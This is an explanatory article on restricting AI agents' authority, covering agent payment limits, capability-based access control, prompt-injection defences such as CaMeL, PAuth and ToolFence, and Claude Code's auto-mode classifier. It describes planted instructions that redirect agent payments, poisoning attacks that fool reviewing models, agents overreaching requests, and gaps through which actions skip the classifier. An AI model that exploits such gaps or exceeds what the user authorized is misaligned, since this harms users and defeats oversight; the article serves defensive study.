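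Ramp also limits agents by category, and its *Limits & restrictions* lists 13 merchant codes they can't use, including those for betting, dating services, securities brokers and pharmacies. An agent therefore can't buy plasters for the office first-aid kit at a pharmacy, although the list wouldn't stop it from buying them at a supermarket.

The agent supplies most of the details for the new card. Ramp instructs it to provide the merchant's name, web address and country, the amount, and a reason for the purchase. An agent misled by a planted instruction may request a card for a fraudulent shop, and the one-merchant limit won't help. The fund's spending limit and merchant rules offer better protection because the company sets them in advance. Agents also supply the details at Stripe, a payments company. *Enable agents to spend* requires an amount and an explanation for every request, plus the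 merchant's name and web address for a one-time card number.

For purchases in ChatGPT, OpenAI and Stripe use a payment token in place of the card number. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* says the buyer's card details go to the merchant's payment provider with limits: one use, a maximum amount, one merchant, one checkout session and an expiry time. Stripe's token was the first to follow this specification.

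The limits identify the checkout session, so the token can't pay for a basket in a different session. But they don't list the goods, so if the basket changed within the session and the total stayed under the maximum, the payment limits alone wouldn't reveal the change. The buyer has to check the items before approving the purchase.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) includes a limit on items. Google announced the protocol in 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for secure sign-in. In version 0.2, the agent drafts two authorizations, called mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. The user approves both on a screen that a language model must not control.

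In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the user wants one pair of shoes, in either of two styles, and one pair of socks. The mandate lists the product numbers and quantities. A basket passes if it contains the socks and either pair of shoes, but fails if it contains both pairs of shoes. A basket with the right shoes, the socks and a gift card would also fail, because every item has to match an entry in the mandate.

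| Limit | Ramp's agent cards | OpenAI and Stripe's token | AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | One merchant, and no blocked codes | One merchant | A list of merchants |
| Amount | The requested amount, within the fund | A maximum | A range, and a total budget for repeated payments |
| Item | None | None, but tied to one checkout session | Product numbers and quantities |
| Uses | One | One | One, unless the user allows repeats |
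| Expiry | First authorization or 12 hours | A set date and time | The shortest time that allows the task, as a recommendation |

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the merchant to compare the basket with the mandate. The credential provider, which supplies the card details, checks the payment limits. It receives a code that identifies the basket but no list of the goods. This protects the buyer's privacy, but it leaves the item check to a party that profits from the sale. The signed mandates and receipts can show that the merchant accepted an order for the wrong items, so AP2 may help the buyer win a dispute even when it hasn't prevented the purchase.

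Product numbers also limit what the user can ask for. AP2's item check can't test for "any decent black pens", so the agent has to turn the request into a list of particular pens and show it to the user. If the request doesn't specify a product, the merchant can require the user to come back and confirm the purchase.

Limits on repeated payments require a record of earlier payments. Under AP2, the agent must not use the same mandate for another purchase unless the merchant or credential provider has rejected the previous attempt. An agent following an attacker's instructions may ignore this rule, so whoever checks the mandate should also track its use.

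## Granting access to specific objects instead of categories

Conditions narrow a category, but the agent can still request anything in it, and the checker has to recognize every bad request. Another approach is to replace "may write files" with "may write this file", so that the agent has no way to reach the others. Operating-system designers developed this approach long before AI agents existed, one of them as the result of an accident.

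### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, collected statistics on which language features people used and saved them in a file called STAT. To let it write that file, the staff gave the compiler permission to write to any file in its own directory, SYSX. The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

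Users could also have the compiler write debugging information to a file of their choice. One user had learned the name of the billing file, and this is what followed:

1. The user ran the compiler and gave BILL as the file for the debugging output. The user had no right to write to BILL.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to files in SYSX, and it could.
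4. The compiler wrote the debugging information over the billing records and destroyed them.

Every label was correct, since BILL was in SYSX and the compiler had permission to write there. The category was too broad, because the compiler needed only STAT. Narrowing the permission to STAT would have protected BILL, but a user could still have named STAT and destroyed the statistics. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes a simplified version in which the compiler has to write the billing records itself, so even the shortest possible allowlist includes the file that the user destroys.

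Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. The company let it write statistics and the user let it write output, but it had no way to indicate which authority it was using for a particular file. He called such a program a confused deputy.

Adding checks to the compiler didn't look promising. The compiler could refuse any output file in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to files there. If it refused only BILL, someone would have to update it whenever another sensitive file appeared in the directory. Changing the system's general rules was no better, because each new permission made some secure program insecure and each new restriction broke a working one. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

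Tymshare then let programs choose between their own authority and the user's. The compiler could use the user's authority for the debugging output, so the request to open BILL would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the system also had permissions that didn't concern files.

### Handing over a capability

A capability identifies one object and carries the right to use it. Miller and colleagues count Dennis and Van Horn's 1966 design for shared computers as a capability system. The design gave each computation a numbered list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a block of stored data, and recorded whether the computation could read it, write to it or run it as a program. A program used an object by giving the object's number in the list. The operating system kept the list, so a program couldn't invent an entry for something it had no right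 to use.

With such a list, Hardy's compiler might hold these capabilities:

| Entry | Object | Permitted action | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's source code | Read | The user |
| 2 | STAT | Write | The company |
| 3 | The file for debugging output | Write | The user |

The user must now hand over a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. Someone who has no right to write to BILL has no such capability to hand over. If the compiler needed to write billing records, it would have a fourth entry for BILL, but the debugging output would still go to entry 3.

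A careless programmer could still send the debugging output to entry 2. Miller and colleagues accept that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs. But the programmer can see which permission each line of code uses, and a user can't cause the mistake by choosing a particular file name.

### What capabilities add to access lists

Most file systems use access lists, which record who may use each file. Many people regarded access lists and capabilities as two ways of storing the same facts. In a table with a row for each program and a column for each file, an access list is one column and a capability list is one row. Miller and colleagues object that the table shows only who has access at one moment. It leaves out how programs use their permissions and how the permissions change. They compare file permissions on Unix and Windows NT with "object capabilities", the kind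 found in most capability systems:

| Property | Unix and Windows NT files | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object also conveys the right to use it | No | Yes |
| A program selects the authority for each request | No | Yes |
| Each running program can have its own permissions | No | Yes |
| Programs manage the permissions they hold | No, whoever controls a file edits its list | Yes |
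| An object can itself be a program with permissions | No | Yes |
| A program can pass a permission only to programs it has access to | No | Yes |
| Permissions can cover individual new objects | Yes | Yes |

Giving each running program its own permissions is important for least privilege. On an ordinary system, permissions belong to the user's account, so a game can read the user's tax records. Capabilities let the user start the game with access to only its own saved scores.

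Something called a "capability" may have none of these properties. POSIX, a family of standards for Unix-like systems, uses the term for a fixed set of broad permissions, one of which lets a program change the owner of any file on the machine. These permissions are categories, so granting one doesn't limit the program to a specific object.

### Objections to capabilities

Miller and colleagues argue that a program can copy a capability to another program only if it can already reach that program. They are replying to critics who have argued that capabilities spread out of control, because any program that has one can copy it to another. For example, an editor that holds a capability for a letter can pass that capability to the printer program only if it also holds one for the printer program. Someone who doesn't trust the printer program can withhold that second capability from the editor.

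In 1984, W. E. Boebert published an influential argument that this wasn't enough. He considered a computer with secret and public data, where secret programs may read public data but must not write to it. A public program could store its capability for writing public data in public memory. A secret program could then read that capability and use it to copy secrets into the public data.

The argument assumes that a program that can read data can also collect any capabilities stored with it. Most capability systems separate data from capabilities, so a program can have permission to read public data without permission to take the capabilities stored with it. Boebert's attack works in the few systems where a capability is just a string of characters, like a password, unless the designers have added other protections.

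Keeping capabilities apart from data doesn't stop one program from acting for another. A program that can read a letter and send messages can send the letter's text to a program that has no capability for the letter, and access lists have the same weakness.

Another objection is that nobody can take a capability back once another program holds it. The usual solution is to give that program a capability for a go-between instead of for the object itself. Suppose an office wants a contractor's program to read a client's file for one week. The office creates a small forwarding program that passes requests on to the file, and gives the contractor a capability for the forwarder. At the end of the week, the office turns off the forwarder. The contractor's capability and any copies the contractor has passed on still exist, but they no longer give access to the file.

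D. D. Redell described this method in 1974. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro argue that later "proofs" that capability systems can't revoke access looked only at the arrangement of permissions. Such an analysis leaves out what a forwarder does with each request, which is how the method works. The office does have to plan ahead, because if it gives the contractor direct access to the file, it will have no forwarder to switch off.

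Auditing is a more serious difficulty, and *Capability Myths Demolished* doesn't discuss it. On an ordinary system, an auditor can find out who can open a file by reading the file's access list. In a capability system, the auditor would have to search every program's list of capabilities and trace every forwarder. Finding out what one program can reach is easier, and that is often the more urgent question about an AI agent. A forwarder can also log each use of the file. But Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action by an agent to be traceable to a person, which means the log must also show who handed over the capability.

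Gutmann (2015), in a mailing-list message named after the paper *Capability Myths Demolished*, complains more broadly that anyone can "demolish" myths with carefully chosen examples and solutions that don't have to work in practice. He doesn't identify a capability system that failed, and Miller and colleagues can point to several that people built. Hardy, whose company developed one of them, reports that its capability-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms.

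He also warns that systems that added capabilities to traditional permissions sometimes had the disadvantages of both. Anyone who wants to use capabilities today is likely to face this problem, since most existing software relies on file names and user accounts.

### Letting the user's choice grant access

Anderson (2017) observes in *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques* that users often need finer control than traditional Unix systems provide, such as sharing a single contact or letting someone manage one calendar. Few users would write a rule for each contact, but users already select specific objects as they work, and a system can treat each selection as permission to use that object.

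The text editor in the previous section needed access to a whole home folder, because nobody could predict which files its user would open. A file dialog can remove that need:

1. The user clicks "Open", and the editor asks the operating system for a file.
2. A separate, trusted program with access to all the user's files displays them in a window.
3. The user picks a letter.
4. The trusted program opens the letter and gives the editor a capability for it.

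The editor never gets access to the other files, and the user does no extra work. Sharma and colleagues describe a similar design for uploads, in which dragging a file onto a special part of the screen authorizes the upload of only that file.

The editor must not control the file-picking window, because it could then report that the user had picked a different file. The user can also pick the wrong file, such as last year's contract instead of this year's. Some programs need files that nobody picks one by one, such as the hundreds of source files in a programming project. The user can pick the project's folder instead, but this again gives the program some access it doesn't need.

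### Capsicum and the Chromium browser

When a program opens a file on ordinary Unix, the kernel gives it a number called a file descriptor, which the program uses for all later reads and writes. Miller and colleagues describe file descriptors as nearly equivalent to object capabilities.

Capsicum, presented in 2010, adds the missing restrictions. A program opens what it needs, or receives file descriptors from another program, and then enters "capability mode". From then on, the kernel no longer lets the program open a file just by knowing its name. A descriptor can also carry narrower rights, so that a program can read a file but not change it.

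The designers tested Capsicum on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. A browser has to interpret web pages, images and scripts from untrusted sources, any of which could exploit a flaw in its code. Chromium interprets them in separate "renderer" processes. With Capsicum, the main browser process keeps the user's full access, while each renderer runs in capability mode and can use only the resources it has been given.

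Capsicum's designers compared it with the methods that Chromium used to confine its renderers on other systems. Capsicum took about 100 lines, while the other methods took from hundreds of lines of code or policy to about 22,000 lines of C++, and some needed special privileges to set up. The designers also found significant weaknesses in all the other methods, caused by flaws in the methods themselves or by incorrect use.

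The line counts measure programmers' work, not security, and they come from the people who built Capsicum. Chromium was also an easy case, because its developers had already divided it into processes. A program that opens files by name throughout its code would need more changes. Some smaller programs needed very little work, such as the network monitoring tool tcpdump, which took about ten lines of changes. Confining the compression program gzip added 2.4 milliseconds to each run.

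### Turning a request into grants

An AI agent under prompt injection is a confused deputy too. Its user gives it a sentence instead of a file descriptor, so a language model usually has to translate that sentence into specific grants. Like Progent, the research systems CaMeL, PAuth and ToolFence have a model write the first grants before it receives any outside material.

| | CaMeL | PAuth | ToolFence |
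|---|---|---|---|
| What the model writes | A program that carries out the task | Code from which software works out the expected calls | A list of permitted calls, with limits on their details |
| What the model sees | The user's request | The request and the tools' specifications | The request and reviewed tool specifications |
| What checks the agent's actions | The software that runs the program | The online service that receives the call | Software between the agent and its tools |

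Li, Cao and Xiao explain in *ToolFence* (2026) that CaMeL uses two models. The first reads the user's request and writes a short program. If the program needs something from an email, such as an address, the second model reads the email and returns the address as a value. The second model can't add steps to the program, so an instruction hidden in the email can't make the agent delete files.

CaMeL's software also labels each value with its origin and who may see it, and enforces rules based on these labels. CaMeL's term for these labels is "capabilities", although they are attached to data and don't grant access to an object. An attacker can still influence the result by putting a false address in the email, because the program may use that address.

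Sharma and colleagues introduce PAuth in *Beyond OAuth*. It has each online service work out its own grants. Suppose a user with a Citi credit card balance of $1,200 asks an agent to pay a quarter of the balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000.

1. The user signs the request digitally, and the agent's software sends it to both banks.
2. A language model at Chase translates the request into simple code. Ordinary software then works out which payment to expect: a quarter of the balance, paid to Citi, if the balance is over $1,000.
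3. Citi sends the agent the balance with a digital signature.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches Citi's signed figure. Chase checks the signature, does the calculation and makes the payment.

If the agent asks to pay $301, or to send the $300 to a stranger, Chase asks the user first. The agent can't change the balance without invalidating Citi's signature.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 fully specified tasks and 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth completed every task without asking the user for further approval, and it stopped all 634 calls to ask for approval. The researchers issued these calls directly, so the result doesn't depend on whether a model would have obeyed an attacker. But the test conditions were favourable, because the tasks were clearly worded and every necessary tool was available.

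PAuth also has drawbacks outside the test. Every service has to interpret the request, which cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task. Each service also sees the whole request, so a bank might learn about a medical appointment mentioned in the same message. An agent could also repeat a payment by reusing an authorized call in another session, because PAuth relies on the service to prevent this.

### One payment through ToolFence

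ToolFence checks calls on the agent's side, so the online services don't have to change. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay. During the task, the agent reads a web page with a planted instruction to send the money to someone called Mallory.

Before the agent reads anything, a language model receives the user's request and a list of tools that the system's operator has reviewed. It doesn't see the descriptions supplied by outside toolmakers, since those could contain planted instructions too. In simplified form, it produces this grant:

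```
tool:       send_money
recipient:  BillPay   (from the user's request)
amount:     100       (from the user's request)
uses:       1
```

Here the recipient and amount must match values in the request. In other tasks, a value may have to come from a particular source, such as a bill the user named. The agent can choose non-sensitive details itself.

When the agent requests a payment, ordinary software checks it against the grant. A call passes only if

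right stage of the task AND right tool and effect AND every detail within its limits AND uses left > 0.

| Payment the agent requests | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $100 to Mallory | Blocked | The grant is for BillPay |
| $199 to BillPay | Blocked | The grant is for $100 |
| $100 to BillPay | Allowed | Everything matches, and one use is left |
| Another $100 to BillPay | Blocked | No uses are left |

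The planted instruction gives the agent Mallory's name but no right to pay Mallory, much as Hardy's user knew the billing file's name but had no capability for it. The limit on uses also blocks the duplicate payment, which a rule about the recipient and amount would allow.

ToolFence reserves the single use before it sends the payment, so two simultaneous requests can't both succeed. If the payment definitely fails, the use becomes available again. If the connection drops and nobody knows whether the payment went through, the use stays reserved until someone finds out.

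The first set of grants may omit something the task needs. For example, if a user asks the agent to reply to an email with a certain file, the model may not have included a grant to search for the file. A separate model then decides whether to add a grant. It receives the user's request, the tool and the required source of each detail, but not the details themselves.

ToolFence can also use a model to judge individual calls. This model may see up to 400 characters of the text that a detail came from, so an attacker who controls that text has a limited opportunity to influence the model.

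### Results for attacks and completed tasks

Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with other defences on several sets of simulated tasks. The table shows results for one language model, Qwen3-max. The tasks in AgentDojo contain planted instructions like those described earlier, while those in AgentLAB spread an attack over several emails, files or calendar entries.

| Defence | Successful attacks, AgentDojo | Tasks completed without an attack, AgentDojo | Tasks completed under attack, AgentDojo | Successful attacks, AgentLAB |
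|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 66.3% | 55.2% | 76.3% |
| Tools chosen in advance | 1.5% | 48.3% | 46.2% | 40.4% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 43.1% | 45.2% | 35.2% |
| ToolFence | 0.0% | 64.3% | 62.1% | 29.4% |

CaMeL and ToolFence both stopped every AgentDojo attack, but the agent finished many fewer tasks with CaMeL. Tasks took about 82 seconds on average with CaMeL, 10 with ToolFence and 6 with no defence. Li and colleagues had adapted CaMeL, a competitor's system, to their own setup, which may have put it at a disadvantage. But in the *Ajar* tests, CaMeL also often blocked calls the agent needed.

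The clearest evidence for specific grants comes from an experiment with Llama 3.3 70B on another set of tasks. The researchers switched off only ToolFence's checks on sensitive details such as recipients. Successful attacks rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, while the share of tasks completed under attack hardly changed, going from 44.3% to 45.0%.

Another experiment added the limits one at a time, using 285 unauthorized calls and 227 legitimate ones. In its banking tasks, grants that specified only the tool let through 89% of the unauthorized calls. Also specifying the source of each detail reduced this to 85%, specifying the stage of the task reduced it to 45%, and limiting the number of uses reduced it to 6%. No legitimate call failed at any point. However, the researchers deliberately included repeated calls and calls made at the wrong stage, so the large drops don't show how often agents make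 such calls.

ToolFence did worst against the attacks in AgentLAB, which succeeded between 20% and 38% of the time, depending on the model. An attacker can plant false information in several records to make a harmful step look necessary for the task, and the reviewing model may then grant permission for it. The attacks had been written for a different model and stayed the same throughout the test, so an attacker who designed one specifically for ToolFence might do better.

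### When the request is ambiguous

Granting access to specific objects requires details that people often leave out. When Sharma and colleagues ran PAuth on the original wording of their 100 tasks, only 71 finished without asking the user for approval. In one original task, the user asks the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels". The researchers' clearer version gives her name and email address and names two channels.

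PAuth encourages agents to look up missing details, highlight them in a rewritten request and ask the user to sign it. This gives the user one request to check instead of a series of calls. But if an attacker has planted a false email address where the agent looks, the rewritten request will contain it. The user then has to notice that the address is wrong, and the tests of approval prompts described earlier suggest that many people wouldn't.

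Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem from excess permission. They also expect most translation errors to block legitimate calls, since a mistaken grant is unlikely to match an attacker's call by chance.

That reasoning doesn't cover a misunderstanding shared by the bank's model and the agent. Suppose the user writes "pay Ana and Ben $50", meaning $25 each. If the model and the agent both interpret this as $50 each, the agent's payments will match the grant and the bank will make them. Before anyone relies on such a system, testers should give it requests with two reasonable meanings and check whether it asks which one the user intended.

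### When nobody can name the object yet

Nobody can grant an agent a capability for a file it hasn't found yet. If a user asks an agent to find out why a program keeps crashing, the first log it reads may point to another program, whose settings are stored elsewhere. In the tests with Llama 3.3 70B, preventing ToolFence from adding grants during a task reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, compared with 40.1% for an agent with no defence.

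The person in charge can sometimes let an agent read more objects than it can change. For example, an agent might be allowed to read all the bug reports in a project but change only the one the user selects. This protects the other reports from damage, though the agent can still leak what it reads.

Parkinson and colleagues propose lending access to the agent. The agent starts with very little access and can borrow more, such as permission to write to one code repository, within limits set by its owner. Each loan expires, and while it lasts it uses up a budget that refills over time. In their example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3, and changing settings or other people's access 9.

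The cost also rises as the agent approaches a dangerous combination of text from strangers, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change things. If the agent has had *k* of these three, including the one it is requesting, the weight is multiplied by

1 / (1 − *k*/3).

The multiplier is 1.5 for one and 3 for two, and the system refuses any request that would complete the set. Returning a loan doesn't reduce *k* during the same session, because the agent may still retain what it read.

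Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested the idea, and they leave open whether a language model would use the costs sensibly. The agent would also choose which object to borrow, so an attacker could steer it to the wrong repository if the owner's limits allow access to it.

### When the agent misuses the right object

Giving an agent permission to write only one report protects every other file. The agent can still fill that report with false figures, just as a faulty compiler can write nonsense to the correct output file.

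Payments have the same weakness. In the experiment that added ToolFence's limits one at a time, five unauthorized calls still passed once all the limits were in place, all from one banking task. The user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's, so payments to it matched the request.

A grant that takes the recipient from a named bill has a similar weakness, because anyone who can alter the bill can change who gets the money. To catch this, the person in charge needs evidence from a source other than the bill, such as the account number the supplier used for earlier payments.

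## Judging each action against the task it serves

A specific grant limits the details of an action, such as who receives a payment, but does not establish whether the task called for it. A person reviewing the agent's work would check this directly, and software can attempt to do the same by comparing each proposed action with the user's request. This is difficult because the same action can serve the task in one situation and not in another.

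### What makes an action serve a purpose

*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) defines an action as being for a purpose if it belongs to a plan for achieving that purpose. In the paper's example, a hospital physician also owns a private practice that analyzes X-rays. The physician takes a patient's X-ray and sends the medical record to the practice. The rules allow sending the record for treatment but not for profit.

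In the formal version, each purpose gives every action a score that depends on the situation. A plan for that purpose chooses the actions with the highest expected total,

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rᵢ is the score at step *i* and γ is a number below 1 that makes later scores count for less. The plan also can't contain steps that add nothing.

In the example, a diagnosis scores 12 for treatment and each referral to the practice scores 9 for profit. If the X-ray alone doesn't give a diagnosis, the practice's test does so 80% of the time. The table uses a γ of 0.9.

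| What the X-ray shows | Treatment score if the physician sends the record | Treatment score if not | Purposes that sending it could serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 | 12 | Profit |
| Nothing clear | 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 | 0 | Treatment or profit |

An auditor can conclude that the physician broke the rule if the X-ray already showed the problem. If the X-ray was inconclusive, the referral fits both purposes, and the auditor can't tell which one the physician had. Tschantz and colleagues therefore consider proving compliance "practically impossible". They add that a physician who makes such a referral at least acts as an honest one would have. Acting that way is usually enough to satisfy a limit on an agent, because the intended scope doesn't depend on the agent's motive.

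An action can serve a purpose without being necessary for it, as when either of two permissions would do. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011), an earlier version of the work, describes a physician who must send a record to one of two specialists, where either referral would be for treatment.

The definition matches how most people use the word. Tschantz and colleagues surveyed 187 people about a hospital worker who shared a record under a rule that allowed sharing only for treatment. When the worker had planned to treat the patient, 95% thought the worker had obeyed the rule, even though the treatment failed. When the worker had planned to cut costs, 71% thought the worker had broken it, even though the treatment succeeded. However, the respondents were told the worker's plan, which a real checker rarely knows.

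The formal method also needs a model of every situation the agent could face. With only three patients in the model, one check took 4 to 70 minutes on a laptop. That may be acceptable for a later audit, but it is too slow for a check before every command.

### The classifier in Claude Code

Anthropic's Claude Code uses a language model to make a quicker and less exact judgment. In "auto mode", this model, called the classifier, decides whether an action may run. It replaces most of the approval prompts, which users had largely been accepting. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026. In recent versions it is the usual starting mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation.

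Fixed rules settle many actions before they reach the classifier. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without involving the classifier, apart from some protected files. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder normally go to the classifier.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. These are left out because a persuasive explanation could lead the classifier to make a mistake, and planted instructions usually arrive in tool results. But without them, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up.

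Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. When the classifier also received the explanations and results, it did worse on a test of overreaching actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

The classifier works in two stages:

1. It gives a quick yes or no, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If it finds no problem, the action runs.
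2. If it flags the action, it looks at the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding.

The classifier has to decide whether the user authorized this particular action, not just whether it relates to the user's goal. For example, a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but a request to "force-push this branch" does.

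When the classifier refuses an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

### Anthropic's first results

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached. An employee had denied the action in some of these cases, and someone had flagged it afterwards in others.

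| Stages used | Ordinary calls wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cut the number of wrongly blocked calls from about 850 to about 40, but it also let through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. Even if only 0.4% of the calls that should be allowed are blocked, a session with 100 of them has about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong refusal, assuming errors are independent. The agent can usually continue another way, so most of these refusals lead to a retry and don't stop the task.

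The 17% figure is much less certain than the 0.4% because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. A standard 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%, and it doesn't account for how Anthropic found the cases. The sample leaves out overreaching actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also have been more likely to miss.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

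### People and the classifier on the same commands

In the study of approval prompts described earlier, 143 of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic gave the classifier the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

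The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so a person clicking through prompts would have caught very little that the classifier missed.

The result is weaker evidence about careful reviewers, because the commands were clearly dangerous and the study mainly tested whether people were paying attention. In its first report, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. The August comparison also does not include the number of harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions.

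Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### A stress test with ambiguous requests

An independent test produced much higher error rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. They deliberately made the requests ambiguous and put acceptable and unacceptable targets side by side. In one request, the user asks the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", but the queue also contains someone else's job for that ticket, and the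 two names differ by one letter.

The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. The researchers compared each with a list of the targets that the request covered.

| Actions counted | Out-of-scope actions missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier judged | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

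The file edits skipped the classifier by design. Anthropic reasons that a programmer can review changes to project files later in the version history. But the test environments kept their records of jobs and stored files in the project folder, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command for a job, it often edited the record directly. This gap would pose less risk to a programmer whose project folder contains only source code than to someone who keeps live settings or operational data there.

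The gap explains only part of the result, since the classifier also missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it did judge. It seemed to respond more to how much a command affected than to whether the target belonged to the user. Commands from requests that named a single target got through more often than commands from broad ones, although the mix of tasks accounts for some of the difference. When the work involved important shared systems, the share of missed actions fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the share of legitimate actions blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

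Auto mode still helped slightly overall. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with it and 38 with no permission checks.

Ji and colleagues used a language model to decide which actions were out of scope. A person who checked 50 of its decisions agreed with 44, and reversing the other six would change the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. A bigger limitation is that the test covered one agent model and the April 2026 version of the classifier. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a project contains unsaved work that a command could destroy.

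### Why the error rates differ

The 17% and 81% figures are compatible because the tests contained different actions. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work at one company, where many overreaching actions go well beyond the request. Ji and colleagues chose cases close to the boundary and also counted edits that the classifier never received.

Suppose a share *w* of the dangerous actions in a test are ambiguous. If the classifier misses a share *m₁* of the ambiguous actions and *m₂* of the others, its overall miss rate is

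*w* × *m₁* + (1 − *w*) × *m₂*.

For illustration, if a classifier misses 70% of ambiguous dangerous actions and 5% of other dangerous actions, its overall miss rate would be about 17% on a test where 18% of the dangerous actions are ambiguous. The same classifier would miss 70% on a test where all of them are ambiguous.

The rates for wrongly blocked actions differ for a similar reason. Most of the 10,000 ordinary calls were probably routine, such as running a project's tests, and few would have looked dangerous. In the stress test, even a legitimate action might restart a live service or delete a file.

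Both miss rates may differ at another organization. Someone deciding whether to rely on a classifier should test it on both vague and clear requests from their own staff, and count the two kinds separately.

### How a classifier compares with a fixed list

A classifier's decision depends on the conversation, so it can allow a force-push for a user who asked for one and refuse it for a user who didn't. A fixed list treats both requests the same way. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar reviewer for OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. They write that the reviewer "sacrifices determinism for expressivity".

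Because the classifier relies on the conversation, a limit the user sets can also stop applying. If a user says "don't push" early in a session, the classifier will treat that as a reason to block pushes. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and the shortened version may leave the instruction out. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for any limit that must hold.

A list is also easier to audit than a classifier. Claude Code can print the classifier's rules, but they are written in prose, and nobody can list every action a language model will accept under them. An auditor has to sample the classifier's decisions, both approvals and refusals.

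A classifier has to process part of the conversation for each action, which adds a delay and, for some customers, a charge that a list would not. Lists take more staff time. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that staff at the healthcare company Garner Health used to maintain lists of approved commands by hand. The lists often blocked commands that the staff had joined together.

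Someone can mislead a classifier into approving an action it should block. A fixed list doesn't have this weakness, although its labels may be false. Testing can make a classifier harder to mislead. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with invented attacks, and Anthropic used the findings to improve the classifier, reducing its miss rate from 12% to 7%. In a separate evaluation, three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 prompt injection attempts, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because even without it, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models.

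### Using a list and a classifier together

A fixed list can limit how much harm a classifier's mistakes do. Let L be the set of actions that an allowlist permits and J the set that the classifier approves. If an action has to pass both checks, the agent can carry out only the actions in

L ∩ J.

The classifier can shrink this set but can't add anything from outside L, so even if it approved every request, the agent would have no more access than the list alone gives it.

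Claude Code's usual arrangement gives a different guarantee. Let A be the actions that fixed rules allow without review, and D the actions that deny rules block. Leaving aside those that need the user's approval, the agent can carry out the actions in

(A ∪ J) \ D.

Here a mistake by the classifier can permit anything outside D. Deny rules still hold, because Anthropic's software, not the model, enforces them. But whoever writes them has to anticipate each dangerous action, as with any blocklist.

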